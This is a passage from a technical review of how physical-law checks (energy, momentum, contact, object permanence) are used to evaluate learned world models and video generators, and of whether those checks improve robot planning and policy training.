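A model trained on images must also learn coordinates to which Hamilton's equations can apply. Greydanus and colleagues compressed two successive frames of a pendulum into two numbers and applied the equations to those. An extra loss made the second number behave like the rate of change of the first. The rollouts stayed close to the true motion for hundreds of frames, but the test was limited to a pendulum that had no motor and swung by at most 30 degrees.

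Wang and colleagues found that Hamiltonian structure alone doesn't make a network learn the right coordinates. When they trained a Hamiltonian network only to predict future frames, a linear readout of its latent state left 72 percent of the variation in momentum unexplained. Tying the learned momentum to the motion observed between frames reduced this to 35 percent. The readout could recover position only because a fixed renderer converted the latent positions to images. Without that renderer, it left 89 percent of the variation in position unexplained.

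In *LaWM* (May 2026), Xiao and Ghaffari build a Lagrangian into the transition rule of a latent model. An encoder turns each frame into a latent position q, and the difference between successive positions serves as the velocity. The model learns a mass and a potential energy for these positions, then chooses the next one to satisfy a discrete version of the Euler-Lagrange equation. For a constant mass m, the equation reduces to

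m (qₖ₊₁ − 2qₖ + qₖ₋₁) / h² = −½ [V′(a) + V′(b)],

where a and b are the midpoints of the last and next steps. This is Newton's second law with an averaged force. Because qₖ₊₁ appears on both sides, the model starts from a constant-velocity guess and corrects it several times. The rule also makes the rollout symplectic in the latent coordinates, provided that the model solves the equation exactly and no outside force acts.

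Xiao and Ghaffari compared this rule with an ordinary neural transition. After the neural transition had produced its rollouts, they adjusted them to reduce the same equation's residual. In a controlled test, the adjustment cut the residual to about a sixth of its original value, but the drift in learned energy fell only from 0.272 to 0.266. With the equation as the transition rule, the drift was 0.028.

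For the image experiments, they scored how constant a quantity remains over time, using

1 / (1 + standard deviation / |mean|).

For example, the horizontal acceleration of a uniformly accelerating object should get a score near 1. LaWM scored higher than the adjusted rollouts on 14 of 17 quantities. It did worse on damped swings, objects that change size and objects that deform. Xiao and Ghaffari attribute this to the lack of outside forces in their formulation.

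This score measures constancy rather than accuracy. For accelerating objects, LaWM scored 0.90 and the reference motion scored 0.85, so LaWM's predictions were more constant than the motion they were supposed to match. LaWM also predicted robot videos slightly better than RoboScape, an earlier world model. However, no planner or reinforcement learner used LaWM, so these results don't show whether it is harder to exploit.

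### What an energy check still reveals

If a model has a built-in energy, a residual computed with that learned energy tests only the integrator. A port-Hamiltonian network also passes the one-sided check on its learned energy, whatever it has learned about friction. One of Xiao and Ghaffari's controlled tests shows that a small residual of this kind is weak evidence of accuracy. Two altered versions of their model had almost the same drift in learned energy (0.029 and 0.030), but one's squared rollout error was about a hundred times the other's.

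A residual computed with the textbook energy and measured masses is more informative, because it depends on how far the learned energy is from the true one. It would reveal the 0.1 J error of the network that learned a gravity of 10. But the built-in structure removes many of the errors that an energy check detects best and leaves errors along the level set. For example, a Hamiltonian network that learns 1.05 times the true energy of a pendulum makes the timing error from the theory section. The predicted pendulum runs 5 percent too fast, but the true energy, computed from the predicted angle and momentum, stays constant.

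Passing the check is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a plain network. In the earlier example, a plan that passed had an 83 percent chance of being sound. If a conserving model's unsound plans pass 80 percent of the time instead of 20 percent, the chance falls to 54 percent.

Laws that the design doesn't enforce make better checks. Wang and colleagues' ordinary symplectic model can violate conservation of momentum, so a momentum check would still be informative. Their version with G built in calculates the forces between each pair of bodies from their relative positions. These forces are always equal and opposite, so total momentum stays constant however inaccurate the model is. But they don't have to point along the line between the bodies, so angular momentum can still change and is worth checking.

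When a model enforces every relevant conservation law exactly, its conservation residual is zero for good and bad predictions alike, so detecting errors requires another measure. In *Structure-Preserving Neural Surrogates with Tractable Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Propp and colleagues (2026) divide a region into cells and learn the flows between them under an exact conservation constraint. They therefore represent the flows with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of uncertainty with each prediction, and use that range to find the inputs for which their model of a semiconductor diode is reliable.

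## Measuring physical laws in generated video

Checking energy or momentum in a generated video requires calculating speeds from pixels, which takes a length scale and a time scale. Computing energy also requires a mass, but a generated scene contains no real object to measure.

The choice of scale can decide whether a video passes a check. Suppose a generated pendulum swings down from 60 degrees, its rod is 250 pixels long, and its bob passes the bottom at 35 pixels per frame in a video with 25 frames per second. If the rod represents 1 m, the bob moves at 3.5 m/s and has 25 percent too much energy, as in the impossible rollout from the first section. If the rod represents 0.8 m, the bob moves at 2.8 m/s and its energy is correct. The energy is also correct for a 1 m rod if the video runs about 12 percent too fast, and the pixels alone don't show which of these descriptions is true.

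Mass cancels out of the equation of motion for a pendulum, but not out of the equations for a collision between two objects of unknown material. Mehta and Baviskar's method infers mass and friction from several imagined pushes, but it needs a simulator of the scene. Most researchers who score generated video use other methods.

### Judging, comparing and measuring

Many benchmarks use a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input. It receives frames from the video and a question, such as whether one object passes through another, and returns a verdict or a score. This method works on any scene, but the verdict depends on how well the model can assess physics. *PhyWorldBench* combines automated scoring with a large human evaluation. It also tests whether generators can follow prompts that call for impossible physics, though this ability offers little advantage in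 a world model used for planning.

A second method compares the generated video with a reference that starts from the same frame. *WorldBench* (2026) uses simulated references, each designed to test one physical concept. Its 425 videos come with exact outlines of every object. The best generator's outlines overlapped the correct ones by only 45 percent on average, according to the *WorldBench* project page. For a single ball, a 45 percent overlap means the ball is out of position by about 30 percent of its diameter. The overlap fell sharply after the first frames, and object permanence was the hardest category for every model.

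A generated video can have low overlap with the reference video and still obey physical laws. Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *WorldPhy* that the same starting image and instruction can lead to many physically plausible motions. If a generated ball leaves the hand slightly faster than the reference ball, the two outlines soon stop overlapping, although both balls obey the same laws.

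Scoring videos by image similarity can also favor generators with less accurate motion. *RigidBench* (Jain and Wu, 2026) scored eight generators on the same 100 simulated scenes using ten measurements, including SSIM, a standard measure of image similarity, and the error in the objects' 3D paths. Generators with higher average SSIM tended to have larger path errors, with a correlation of 0.89. With only eight generators, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98, but even 0.5 would make SSIM a poor guide to motion. In an earlier version of *RigidBench*, with seven generators and ten tasks, the generators that predicted motion best also often had the worst perceptual scores.

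One possible reason is that most of an image is background. If a moving ball covers 1 percent of the frame, a generator that leaves the ball at its starting point still gets about 98 percent of the pixels right. Jain and Wu also fine-tuned a generator, Wan 2.2, on simulated videos. Its path error fell by about 20 percent while its SSIM hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only SSIM would have missed the improvement. Wan's internal activations represented object positions throughout the network. A check might eventually read positions from these activations, although they could differ from the positions in the finished video.

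The third method is to measure quantities in the video and check whether they obey a physical law, as in the earlier sections on models of measured states.

### Measurements without a scale

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 40 tasks designed so that the unknown scales cancel. Each task starts from a generated image, such as a ball about to roll down a slope, and a prompt that describes the experiment. Software then separates the objects in the generated video from the background (segmentation) and follows points on them from frame to frame (tracking), which gives their positions in pixels.

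One task is a projectile launched at 45 degrees. A projectile with launch speed v and angle θ reaches a height H = v² sin²θ / 2g and lands at a distance R = 2v² sin θ cos θ / g, so

H / R = (tan θ) / 4.

For a projectile launched at 45 degrees, the ratio of peak height H to range R is 1/4, whatever the launch speed or the strength of gravity. H and R are both measured in pixels, so the length scale cancels too, as long as the camera views the flight from the side.

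For a ball rolling without slipping, the speed v equals the rotation rate ω times the radius R, so v / (ωR) = 1 regardless of the length scale or frame rate. For example, a ball with a radius of 40 pixels that turns by 0.1 radian per frame should move 4 pixels per frame. In free fall from rest, the distances covered in the first three equal time intervals should be in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5. For two pendulums, the square of the ratio of their periods should equal the ratio of their lengths.

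Cancelling a scale also hides any error in it. If everything in a video falls as slowly as it would on the Moon, the projectile still has H / R = 1/4 and the falling ball still covers distances in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5. The fast pendulum in the theory section has the same kind of timing error.

### From an error to a score

Most of the tests convert an error e into a score between 0 and 1 with

s = 1 / (1 + |e| / a),

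where a is the error that earns half marks. For the projectile, a is 0.10, so a ratio of 0.35 instead of 0.25 scores 0.5. The physics score P is the average for the task's one or two tests, multiplied by 100.

A separate score C, also out of 100, measures consistency. A vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, judges whether the required objects persist and the experiment is visible. The composite score is

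S = 0.15 C + 0.85 P if C is at least 80, and 0.15 C otherwise.

This gate keeps a video from earning physics points when the experiment didn't visibly take place. Gao and colleagues generated four videos per task with each of eight models, 1,280 in all. The best model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, averaged 57.76. The table gives averages over all eight models for some of the tasks:

| Task | Physics score | Composite score | Best model's composite |
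|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid levels in connected vessels | 95.9 | 96.5 | 99.0 |
| Expansion of freezing water | 89.1 | 49.0 | 96.2 |
| Rolling ball | 25.5 | 36.0 | 75.6 |
| Free fall | 13.9 | 26.6 | 34.5 |
| Projectile | 15.0 | 17.7 | 39.0 |
| Collision of equal masses | 5.4 | 15.2 | 26.1 |
| Melting ice with a stone inside | 0.0 | 3.5 | 15.0 |

Every free-fall video passed the gate, but the composite score averaged 26.61, and about 15 of those points came from consistency. If all the videos were equally wrong, a physics score of 13.9 would correspond to an error of about 62 percent. The balls looked continuous and recognizable but didn't accelerate as falling objects do.

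Equal-mass collisions scored even lower, although the test is lenient in one respect. It compares the two balls' total velocity after the collision with the first ball's velocity before it. If the first ball passes through the second and leaves it at rest, the physics score is perfect, as in the earlier example of a collision that conserves both momentum and energy. Balls that stick together also get full marks, even though the prompt specifies an elastic collision. The low average is therefore not due to an overly strict definition of a correct bounce.

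Scores aren't comparable across tasks because the tolerance a varies so much. For the connected vessels, a is the full height of the image or more, so two liquid levels that differ by a tenth of that height still score 0.91. For mirror reflection, a is 90 degrees, so a ray that leaves 45 degrees off scores 0.67. The difference between the scores of 96 for the vessels and 14 for free fall partly reflects these tolerances. For the same reason, an overall score of 57.76 doesn't mean that 58 percent of the physics is right.

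The freezing task shows why the gate is necessary. Water should expand by about 9 percent when it freezes, but with a = 1, a video in which the water never changes scores 95.9 for physics. Wan 2.2 probably failed to show any freezing. It scored 95.8 for physics on this task but zero for consistency, so its composite score was also zero.

### How reliable the measurements are

Gao and colleagues tested their software on 480 simple animations that follow the correct laws, 12 for each task. With the gate switched off, the average physics score was 97.53, so the software rarely marks down correct motion when the objects are easy to track. The test doesn't show how well the software works with blur, shadows or a ball that changes shape. It also doesn't show whether incorrect motion reliably scores low, and the freezing task suggests that it sometimes doesn't.

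They also compared the scores with human ratings of 320 videos. They formed pairs of videos from the same task and counted how often the software and a person put them in the same order, or both rated them equal. On 917 pairs, the software agreed with the reference rater on 51.6 percent. A vision-language model that directly scored the videos agreed on 43.4 percent, and people agreed with each other on 56.6 percent. Ties count as a third possible answer, so 50 percent isn't the chance level.

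The software agrees with people almost as well as they agree with each other, but that is a low standard because people are poor at seeing whether a ball covers distances in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5. In some of the disagreements, the software may be right. Settling this would take realistic videos with violations of known size, since the animations and ratings are not enough.

A low score can have several causes besides bad physics. The simplest is a failed measurement. The test usually scores zero when the software can't recover the required quantity, and Gao and colleagues state that such a zero doesn't establish a violation. All eight models got a physics score of zero in the task with the stone, where the water level should fall slightly once the ice has melted. A video scores zero on this task if the ice never melts, if the level changes by less than the software can resolve, or if the level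 rises.

The gate lowers other scores because videos that fail it cannot earn physics points. Only 56.9 percent of the videos for the ten hardest tasks passed, compared with 89.4 percent for the fifteen easiest.

A generated video can also be physically correct but fail to match the prompt. If the projectile launches at 40 degrees instead of 45, a physically correct flight has H / R = 0.21 and scores 0.71. If a falling ball is already moving at 0.5 m/s in the first frame, and the three intervals last 0.2 seconds each, the distances are in the ratio 1 : 2.3 : 3.6. The ball scores 0.29 on the distance test even though it accelerates correctly. For a planner, the wrong starting speed is still an error, but it needs a different fix from wrong gravity.

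### Momentum and energy in car crashes

In *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the missing scales for car collisions instead of cancelling them. Their benchmark, CrashTwin, gives a generator the opening of a real or simulated crash to continue. Software tracks the two cars, estimates their distance from the camera, subtracts the camera's motion and smooths the resulting paths. The masses come from the simulator or, for real videos, from typical values for each type of vehicle.

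The momentum residual is the change in total momentum divided by the sum of the cars' individual momenta before the crash. The energy score is

max(0, (E_after − E_before) / E_before),

where E is the total kinetic energy and any value above 1 counts as 1. Real crashes lose kinetic energy, so only a gain counts as a violation, as in the one-sided check from the first section.

Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 10 m/s hits an identical parked car. If they lock together and move off at 5 m/s, momentum is unchanged and kinetic energy falls from 75 to 37.5 kJ, so the momentum residual and the energy score are both zero. If the generated video shows them moving off together at 8 m/s, the momentum residual is 0.6 and the energy score is 0.28. If it shows both cars stopping on impact, the momentum residual is 1 but the energy score is zero.

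Lower scores are better in the table:

| Videos | Momentum residual | Energy gain |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated crashes, from the simulator's records | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| The same crashes, reconstructed from video | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Reference videos, real and simulated | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Cosmos-Predict2-14B, the best of eight generators | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| SkyReel-1.3B, the worst | 0.96 | 0.95 |

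The first two rows give the noise floor. The simulated crashes never gain energy, but the reconstruction shows an average gain of 21 percent. Its speed estimates on simulated crashes are off by an average of 4.1 m/s, while the cars travel at 7 to 14 m/s. Overestimating a speed of 10 m/s by 4 m/s nearly doubles the estimated kinetic energy. The averages can still rank generators because the gaps between models are mostly larger than the statistical uncertainty, but a score for a single video is unreliable.

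All the generators score well above this floor, but the excess may not come from badly simulated collisions. When the software detects no contact between the cars, Chen and colleagues assign the video a fixed score of 1 on each collision measure. If 54 percent of the best generator's videos had no detected contact and the rest matched the reference, its momentum residual would equal the reported 0.68. The published averages don't separate missed collisions from badly simulated ones. A missed collision is a serious failure for a driving simulator, but it may not violate any conservation law.

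Tire friction also complicates the measurement because it changes the cars' total momentum. At the limit of grip, it can change a car's speed by about 2 m/s in a quarter of a second. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the largest plausible effect, the best generator's residual fell from 0.68 to 0.57, and in the ranking of the five open models, only two nearly equal ones swapped places.

They then fine-tuned the smaller Cosmos model on crash videos, using training objectives that included the momentum and energy residuals. The momentum residual fell from 0.89 to 0.65 and the energy gain from 0.86 to 0.55. Because training targeted the residuals directly, the lower scores are weaker evidence that the model's physics improved. The fine-tuned model may also produce more collisions, which would lower both averages.

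### How well vision-language judges detect violations

Reka's *PhysicalRealismBench* tests the judges. It consists of 250 pairs of simulated videos that are identical except that one contains a single violation: an object vanishes, passes through another, changes shape, hovers, or starts moving without a cause. For each video, the judge answers one question about each of five laws, and a detection counts as correct only if the judge also identifies the right object and frames.

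The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 39.5 percent. F1 combines the share of violations found with the share of alarms that are correct, so a judge that scores 40 percent on both has an F1 of 40 percent. Only 250 of the 2,500 questions in this test involve violations, so a judge that wrongly flagged 10 percent of the rest would raise 225 false alarms, almost as many as there are violations.

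Reka traced some of the errors to how the models process video. When a random number appeared on every frame, the models reported 80 to 100 percent of the numbers, but they got all of them right when the same frames arrived as separate images. The models can therefore miss an event that lasts one frame. When an object vanished near the edge of the picture, the models often answered that it had left the scene, even if it hadn't been moving outward. Supplying the objects' coordinates as text improved detection substantially, which suggests that the models have learned the relevant physics but extract motion poorly from images.

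Newer judges are better but still unreliable. Chu and colleagues compared several judges with 1,400 human ratings of robot videos, chosen to split about evenly between satisfied and violated criteria. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the human rating 66.8 percent of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 71.1 percent. A smaller model that Chu and colleagues trained on human ratings reached 73.7 percent. On 50 pairs of videos from generators absent from its training data, this model also predicted which video people preferred 76 percent of the time, though with so few pairs the true figure could be from about 62 to 87 percent.

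### Robot videos

Chu and colleagues used their trained judge to score 13 generators on 300 robot tasks. The judge marks each video pass or fail on six physical criteria and on whether it follows the instruction, for a maximum of 7 points. The highest-scoring generator, Kling 3.0, averaged 6.60.

A single violation can make a rollout useless for planning, even when the average score is nearly perfect. Kling's average of 6.60 out of 7 means 0.40 failures per video. If no video failed more than one criterion, 40 percent of the videos would contain a failure. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, the share would be 15 percent, the failure rate on Kling's worst criterion.

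All 13 generators scored lowest on contact causality, which requires objects to respond only to plausible contact, and on support and motion, which covers hovering, wrong falling speeds and unexplained acceleration. The trained judge's accuracy on these criteria was 69.5 and 65.8 percent respectively, two of its three lowest results. The order of the top three generators, which are within 0.05 points of each other, is therefore not very meaningful.

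Some generators show the requested result whether or not the robot causes it. LTX-2.5 Distilled followed the instruction in 89 percent of its videos but passed the contact criterion in only 39 percent, so in at least half of its videos the judge found the instructed outcome but implausible contact. These videos resemble the hallucinated successes that Yin and colleagues found.

*RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) combines measurement with judgments by a vision-language model. To test contact, its software finds the frames in which an object starts to move. It then picks up to 12 frames in which the gripper and the object are closest, and a vision-language model judges from close-up crops whether they touch. Movement with no plausible contact beforehand raises the violation score. A second model reviews 16 frames from the whole video, and the software combines the two results.

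The test for robot deformation is closer to a physics residual. It tracks points on each rigid part of the robot in three dimensions and finds the rotation and translation that best match their positions in an early frame to those in a later one. These should account for all of a rigid part's motion, so any remaining displacement, divided by the part's length, measures how much the part has bent or stretched.

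Yang and colleagues tested five such metrics on 761 generated videos that people had labelled and 130 recordings of real robots. The metrics had an average AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.828 for Gemini 4 Argon, which received 16 evenly spaced frames. An important part of the advantage came from choosing the right frames. For objects that pass through solid surfaces, Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.781 on evenly spaced frames to 0.894 on frames that the geometric analysis had selected, with the same basic prompt. The advantage was smaller on an outside benchmark with its own labels, where the metrics scored between 0.76 and 0.79 and Gemini between 0.74 and 0.78.

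The table shows the percentage of each generator's videos that people labelled as violations and the percentage that the metrics flagged:

| Source of videos | Implausible contact, people | Implausible contact, RoboProbe | Passing through solids, people | Passing through solids, RoboProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano | 19.7 | 23.0 | 10.5 | 29.7 |
| ABot-PhysWorld | 36.9 | 31.5 | 14.6 | 32.3 |
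| Cosmos 2.5 | 43.2 | 43.9 | 11.4 | 28.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 44.8 | 51.5 | 21.6 | 38.4 |
| Wan2.2 5B | 80.5 | 73.8 | 53.1 | 66.4 |
| Real robots | assumed 0 | 17.7 | assumed 0 | 10.0 |

The contact metric ranks the generators in the same order as people do. The solid-surface metric flags almost three times as many of Cosmos3 Nano's videos as people do, so at most 35 percent of those flags can be correct. Each of the five metrics also flags between 8 and 18 percent of the real recordings. Yang and colleagues chose the thresholds using these same videos, so false alarms may be more common on new ones.

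These errors matter more when deciding whether to trust one rollout than when comparing generators. Cost also matters, since each call to the paid judge costs 4 to 7 cents. Calling it once for each of a planner's 1,000 candidate plans would cost $40 to $70.

### Benchmark averages and plans chosen by an optimizer

The benchmarks for video generators use test scenes chosen in advance and report averages over the generated videos. But a planner acts on the rollout it scores highest, and that rollout may rank first because it violates a physical law.

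Cosmos3 Nano has the lowest rate of implausible contact in the table, at about 20 percent. If one in ten of these violations moves the object into the gripper, 2 percent of failed grasps will look like successes. A planner that compares 200 grasps, all of which would fail on the real robot, then has a 98 percent chance of finding at least one false success, assuming the errors are independent. The generator's average score doesn't account for this search, so it may overstate how well the model will work for planning.

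The average can also be too pessimistic. Many of Gao and colleagues' tasks, such as refraction and melting ice, have little to do with moving a robot arm. A generator fine-tuned on one robot and conditioned on its actions may make fewer errors in predicting arm movements than a general text-prompted model. A generator's score also may not predict how well a planner performs with it. The violation rate among the rollouts that the planner selects would be more useful for judging the risk of exploitation, but none of these benchmarks measures it.

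## Whether plausibility checks improve planning and policy training

A plausibility score is useful to a planner only if higher-scoring rollouts tend to come from better actions. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* gives a counterexample in which a simulated robot arm had to move its tip to a target. A video world model generated a rollout for each candidate action, and the planner chose the action whose rollout ended closest to the target. One model produced a sharp video of the tip reaching the target, but the action missed when the simulator executed it. After the researchers repaired the model, its video showed a blurred, ghosted arm, yet the planner chose the best action available.

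Everything in the sharp video was physically possible, because a real arm can reach that position, but the model was wrong about which action would move the arm there. A physical check could catch this error only by comparing the motion with the forces the action produces.

### Model error and data support

The study measures decisions by regret, the difference in value between the best available action and the chosen one. It scales regret so that the best action scores 0 and a random action averages 1.

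Regret depends partly on the model error ε, which is the typical error in the predicted values after subtracting any error that all actions share. It also depends on support, meaning how well the training data cover the planner's actions. The measure of support is the weight

α(x, a) = π(a | x) / π_b(a | x),

where π(a | x) is the probability that the planner takes action a in scene x, and π_b(a | x) is the same probability for the policy that collected the data. If the planner always takes an action that appears in a tenth of the data, its weight is 10.

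These quantities give a certificate for comparing the planner with a rule that always takes some fixed action b:

Cert(b) = predicted advantage of the planner over b − ε ‖α_b − α_π‖.

The double bars denote a root mean square over the training data. The model passes if Cert(b) is above −τ for every b, where τ is the maximum tolerable regret.

Suppose the only actions are pushing left and pushing right, and the planner always pushes left. If 10 percent of the recorded pushes went left, the norm is √(1/0.1 + 1/0.9) = 3.3. With ε = 0.05, model error could account for an advantage of 0.17, so a predicted advantage of 0.3 passes. If only 0.5 percent of the pushes went left, the norm is 14.2 and model error could account for 0.71, so the same prediction fails at any small τ.

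A pass means that, with high probability, no single action taken in every scene would beat the planner by more than τ. This is a weaker guarantee than that the planner chooses well in each scene. A version for individual scenes bounds the regret of one decision, but it checks only actions that the data cover.

The certificate is a statistical test and contains no physical law. Its guarantee assumes that the training clips are independent and that the planner will face the same kinds of scenes. It also assumes that no hidden factor influenced both the recorded actions and their outcomes. For example, if operators pushed harder whenever a block felt heavy, a model given only the images could wrongly learn that hard pushes achieve little.

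In a simulated task of pushing blocks on a table, 22 percent of decisions passed. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When the researchers selected the 22 percent of videos closest to the real outcome pixel by pixel, the regret was 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. This is evidence against using image quality to guide decisions, but not against physical checks such as energy or object permanence, which the researchers didn't test.

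The repair method, CURE, uses the certificate to choose among three remedies: giving rare actions more weight in training, averaging more rollouts, and collecting new data where support is missing. The table shows average regret over four tasks:

| Training clips that depart from the default action | Standard model | Cautious planner with ten models | CURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
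| 5% | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

At the lowest level of support, most of the improvement came from 300 new clips, which alone reduced regret to 0.44. Scoring 128 candidate actions instead of 16 didn't help at that level, and the standard model's regret in the block-pushing task stayed at about 0.76. One of the four tasks used real robot video, but a separate model scored the actions the robot hadn't taken, so the study includes no new trials on a real robot.

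### Projecting an impossible plan onto feasible motion

A planner can also try to repair an implausible rollout instead of rejecting it. In *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models*, Ziakas, Bar and Russo (2026) use a video generator to plan a path from a starting image to a goal image. Some of these plans are impossible because the agent passes through the block it is supposed to push, teleports to the goal, or appears in two places at once.

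Their method, GVP-WM, converts the frames to latent states z and then adjusts the states and the actions a together. It keeps the states similar to the video and the last state close to the goal, while requiring that

z(t+1) − f(z(t), a(t)) = 0.

Here f is a separately trained latent world model, which in practice also receives a few earlier states and actions. The penalty for breaking this rule grows during the optimization, so the plan follows the video at first and the dynamics later. Because f is learned, the rule tests whether two learned models agree, even though its left-hand side looks like a physics residual. If f wrongly predicts that the agent can pass through the block, the repaired plan may send the agent through it too.

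Ziakas and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, pushing a T-shaped block into position and steering around a wall. The table gives success rates in percent, from 50 trials each:

| Method | Block, 25 steps | Block, 50 steps | Wall, 25 steps | Wall, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer actions directly from the video | 0 | 0 | 30 | 14 |
| GVP-WM with the same video generator | 56 | 12 | 86 | 76 |
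| GVP-WM with a generator adapted to the task | 80 | 30 | 94 | 90 |
| Search the latent world model without a video | 74 | 28 | 92 | 74 |
| GVP-WM with videos of an expert | 98 | 72 | 100 | 100 |

The projection made many unusable plans work. But searching the same world model without any video did about as well as GVP-WM with the original generator, or better. With the generator adapted on 100 demonstrations, GVP-WM clearly beat the search only on the longer wall task, with 45 successes against 37. On the block tasks, its lead was at most three trials. However, GVP-WM needed less than a third of the search's planning time.

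Planning with a physically impossible video may be worse than planning without one. When Ziakas and colleagues removed the video from GVP-WM, success on the shorter block task rose from 56 to 68 percent, though a difference of six trials could be chance. In their published examples, the method failed when the video showed the agent passing through the block or teleporting, but sometimes succeeded when the agent appeared in two places at once. A speed or impenetrability check could identify videos that the planner should ignore, but Ziakas and colleagues didn't test this.

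### Discounting suspect rollouts during training

In policy training, a check can reduce the reward for rollouts that look wrong. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) added such a discount to the WoVR world model described earlier. They trained a network to give each eight-frame piece of a rollout a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. They computed the training targets by comparing the depth, motion, visual features and image quality of generated video with those of real video of the same actions. Once trained, the network doesn't need real video, so it can score imagined rollouts. Chen and colleagues describe the target as a proxy that doesn't guarantee physical validity.

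The discounted reward is

(1 − αH) × R,

where R is the original reward and α sets the strength of the discount. The learning method compares the rollouts in a group and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Suppose a group contains a sound success with H = 0.1, a hallucinated success with H = 0.8, and two failures. With α = 0.3, the rewards are 0.97, 0.76, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.43. Training therefore still reinforces the hallucinated success, only less strongly than the sound one. With α = 1, the rewards are 0.9, 0.2, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.275, so training discourages it.

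With α = 0.3, average success on three groups of simulated LIBERO tasks rose from 60.9 to 63.7 percent. One group improved by 8.0 points and another by 2.6, while the third fell by 2.4. With α = 1, the third group gained 2.2 points, but choosing α separately for each group after seeing the results would overstate the method's benefit. Shuffling the scores among rollouts would be a useful control, like the random filter suggested earlier.

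On a real G1 robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for the version without the discount and 27 for the starting policy. The difference of three trials could easily be due to chance. Detecting a true improvement of that size with 80 percent probability would require about 500 trials per policy.

The score seems to detect bad predictions. It had an AUROC of 0.94 on 50 video clips, 18 of which people had labelled as hallucinated. Image quality alone had an AUROC of 0.31, so hallucinated clips tended to have higher image quality than the others. Image quality nevertheless makes up a quarter of the score's training target.

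### Training in a more consistent simulator

Developers can also use the checks to improve the world model before policy training starts. In *Physical Canvas*, Xing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts both camera images and the readings of touch sensors on a two-armed robot's fingertips. They trained it on 3,805 real attempts, including missed grasps and dropped objects.

Three small learned models then guided further training. The first checks whether the scene still contains the same objects. The second checks whether touch and vision agree, since a dropped object shouldn't keep pressing on the fingers. The third checks whether a generated frame shows the task completed. The training target for this third check is the outcome in the real recording, so the world model learns to reproduce failures as well as successes. Of these learned consistency tests, the comparison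 of touch and vision comes closest to a physical law, but it doesn't calculate any forces.

Xing and colleagues first compared success rates in the world model with those on the real robot. Adding the judge of task completion raised the average correlation over four tasks from 0.60 to 0.89, with nine batches of trials per task. They then used reinforcement learning inside the world model to improve π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy. The table gives its real success rates in percent:

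| Task | Before | Trained in the first model | Trained in the consistency-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a test tube in a rack | 50.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 88.3 | 90.0 | 86.6 |
| Separate and sort blocks | 46.6 | 56.6 | 63.3 |
| Restore a Rubik's Cube after one turn | 51.6 | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| Average | 59.1 | 67.5 | 70.8 |

Training in the first model accounts for 8.4 of the 11.7 points gained, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the consistency training. The percentages fit 60 trials per task. If so, the remaining 3.3-point gain has a standard error of about 4 points and could be chance. A second, weaker policy showed the same pattern, with averages of 11.2, 16.6 and 19.1 percent. It never succeeded at the test tube or cube task. If all its imagined attempts at those tasks failed too, they earned the same reward and gave it nothing to learn from.

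The judge of task completion also supplied the reward for policy training, so any error in it could affect both the simulator and the policy's score inside it. The real success rates don't have this problem because people assessed those trials.

### World models that predict too much success

Developers also use world models to estimate how well a policy will work before running it on a robot. Models trained mostly on successful demonstrations tend to overestimate performance, as Yin and colleagues found with missed grasps. In *PAVXploreRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by training a video world model on altered actions, with timing shifted by up to 0.6 seconds, movement size changed by up to 15 percent, and smooth noise added.

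No real video exists for these altered actions, so the reward measures how closely the generated frames match the prediction of a second world model, a version of V-JEPA 2. This is another consistency test between learned models. The reward tended to favour videos in which little moved, much as a motionless scene passes an energy check. To counter this, Wang and colleagues penalised videos that resembled the second model's prediction for a robot that does nothing.

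One study ran two policies on five tasks, with 10 episodes per task on the real robot and in the world model. An existing model, Ctrl-World, often showed success from starting positions where the real robot failed. The study's model, which had extra training, overestimated success less and reproduced failures such as loose grasps. But the two models differ in more than the extra training, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The study also didn't train a policy in the improved model.

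*MiraBench* (2026) measures this kind of optimism separately from physical plausibility. Its optimism score is 0 for a model that predicts failure whenever an action should fail, and 1 for a model that always predicts success. A grip that holds when it should slip, as in the earlier carrot example, can satisfy the physical criteria and still count as optimism.

### The missing trial of a conservation check

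None of these studies tests a plausibility check based on a conservation law. No published trial appears to have measured outcomes in the real environment when a planner or learner rejects or penalizes a world model's rollouts because of their energy or momentum residuals.

Several studies come close to testing whether plausibility checks improve planning or policy training. Ramesh and Ravindran measured the energy error of imagined trajectories but didn't use it to reject any. Bao corrected rollouts with a learned invariant, and Mehta and Baviskar chose among candidate rollouts by physical consistency, but both studies measured only prediction error, not decisions. *Physics-informed Dyna-Style Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Control* (2021) penalizes violations of conservation laws while training the world model that generates the policy's training data, but it doesn't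 check the rollouts that the policy later learns to produce.

The nearest case is a method called PIPER, which Chandra, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization*, tested on simulated robot arms. The policy learns in the MuJoCo simulator itself, not in a learned world model. A network predicts the acceleration c that a motor torque a will cause, and training penalizes the policy by the square of

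r = M c + b − a.

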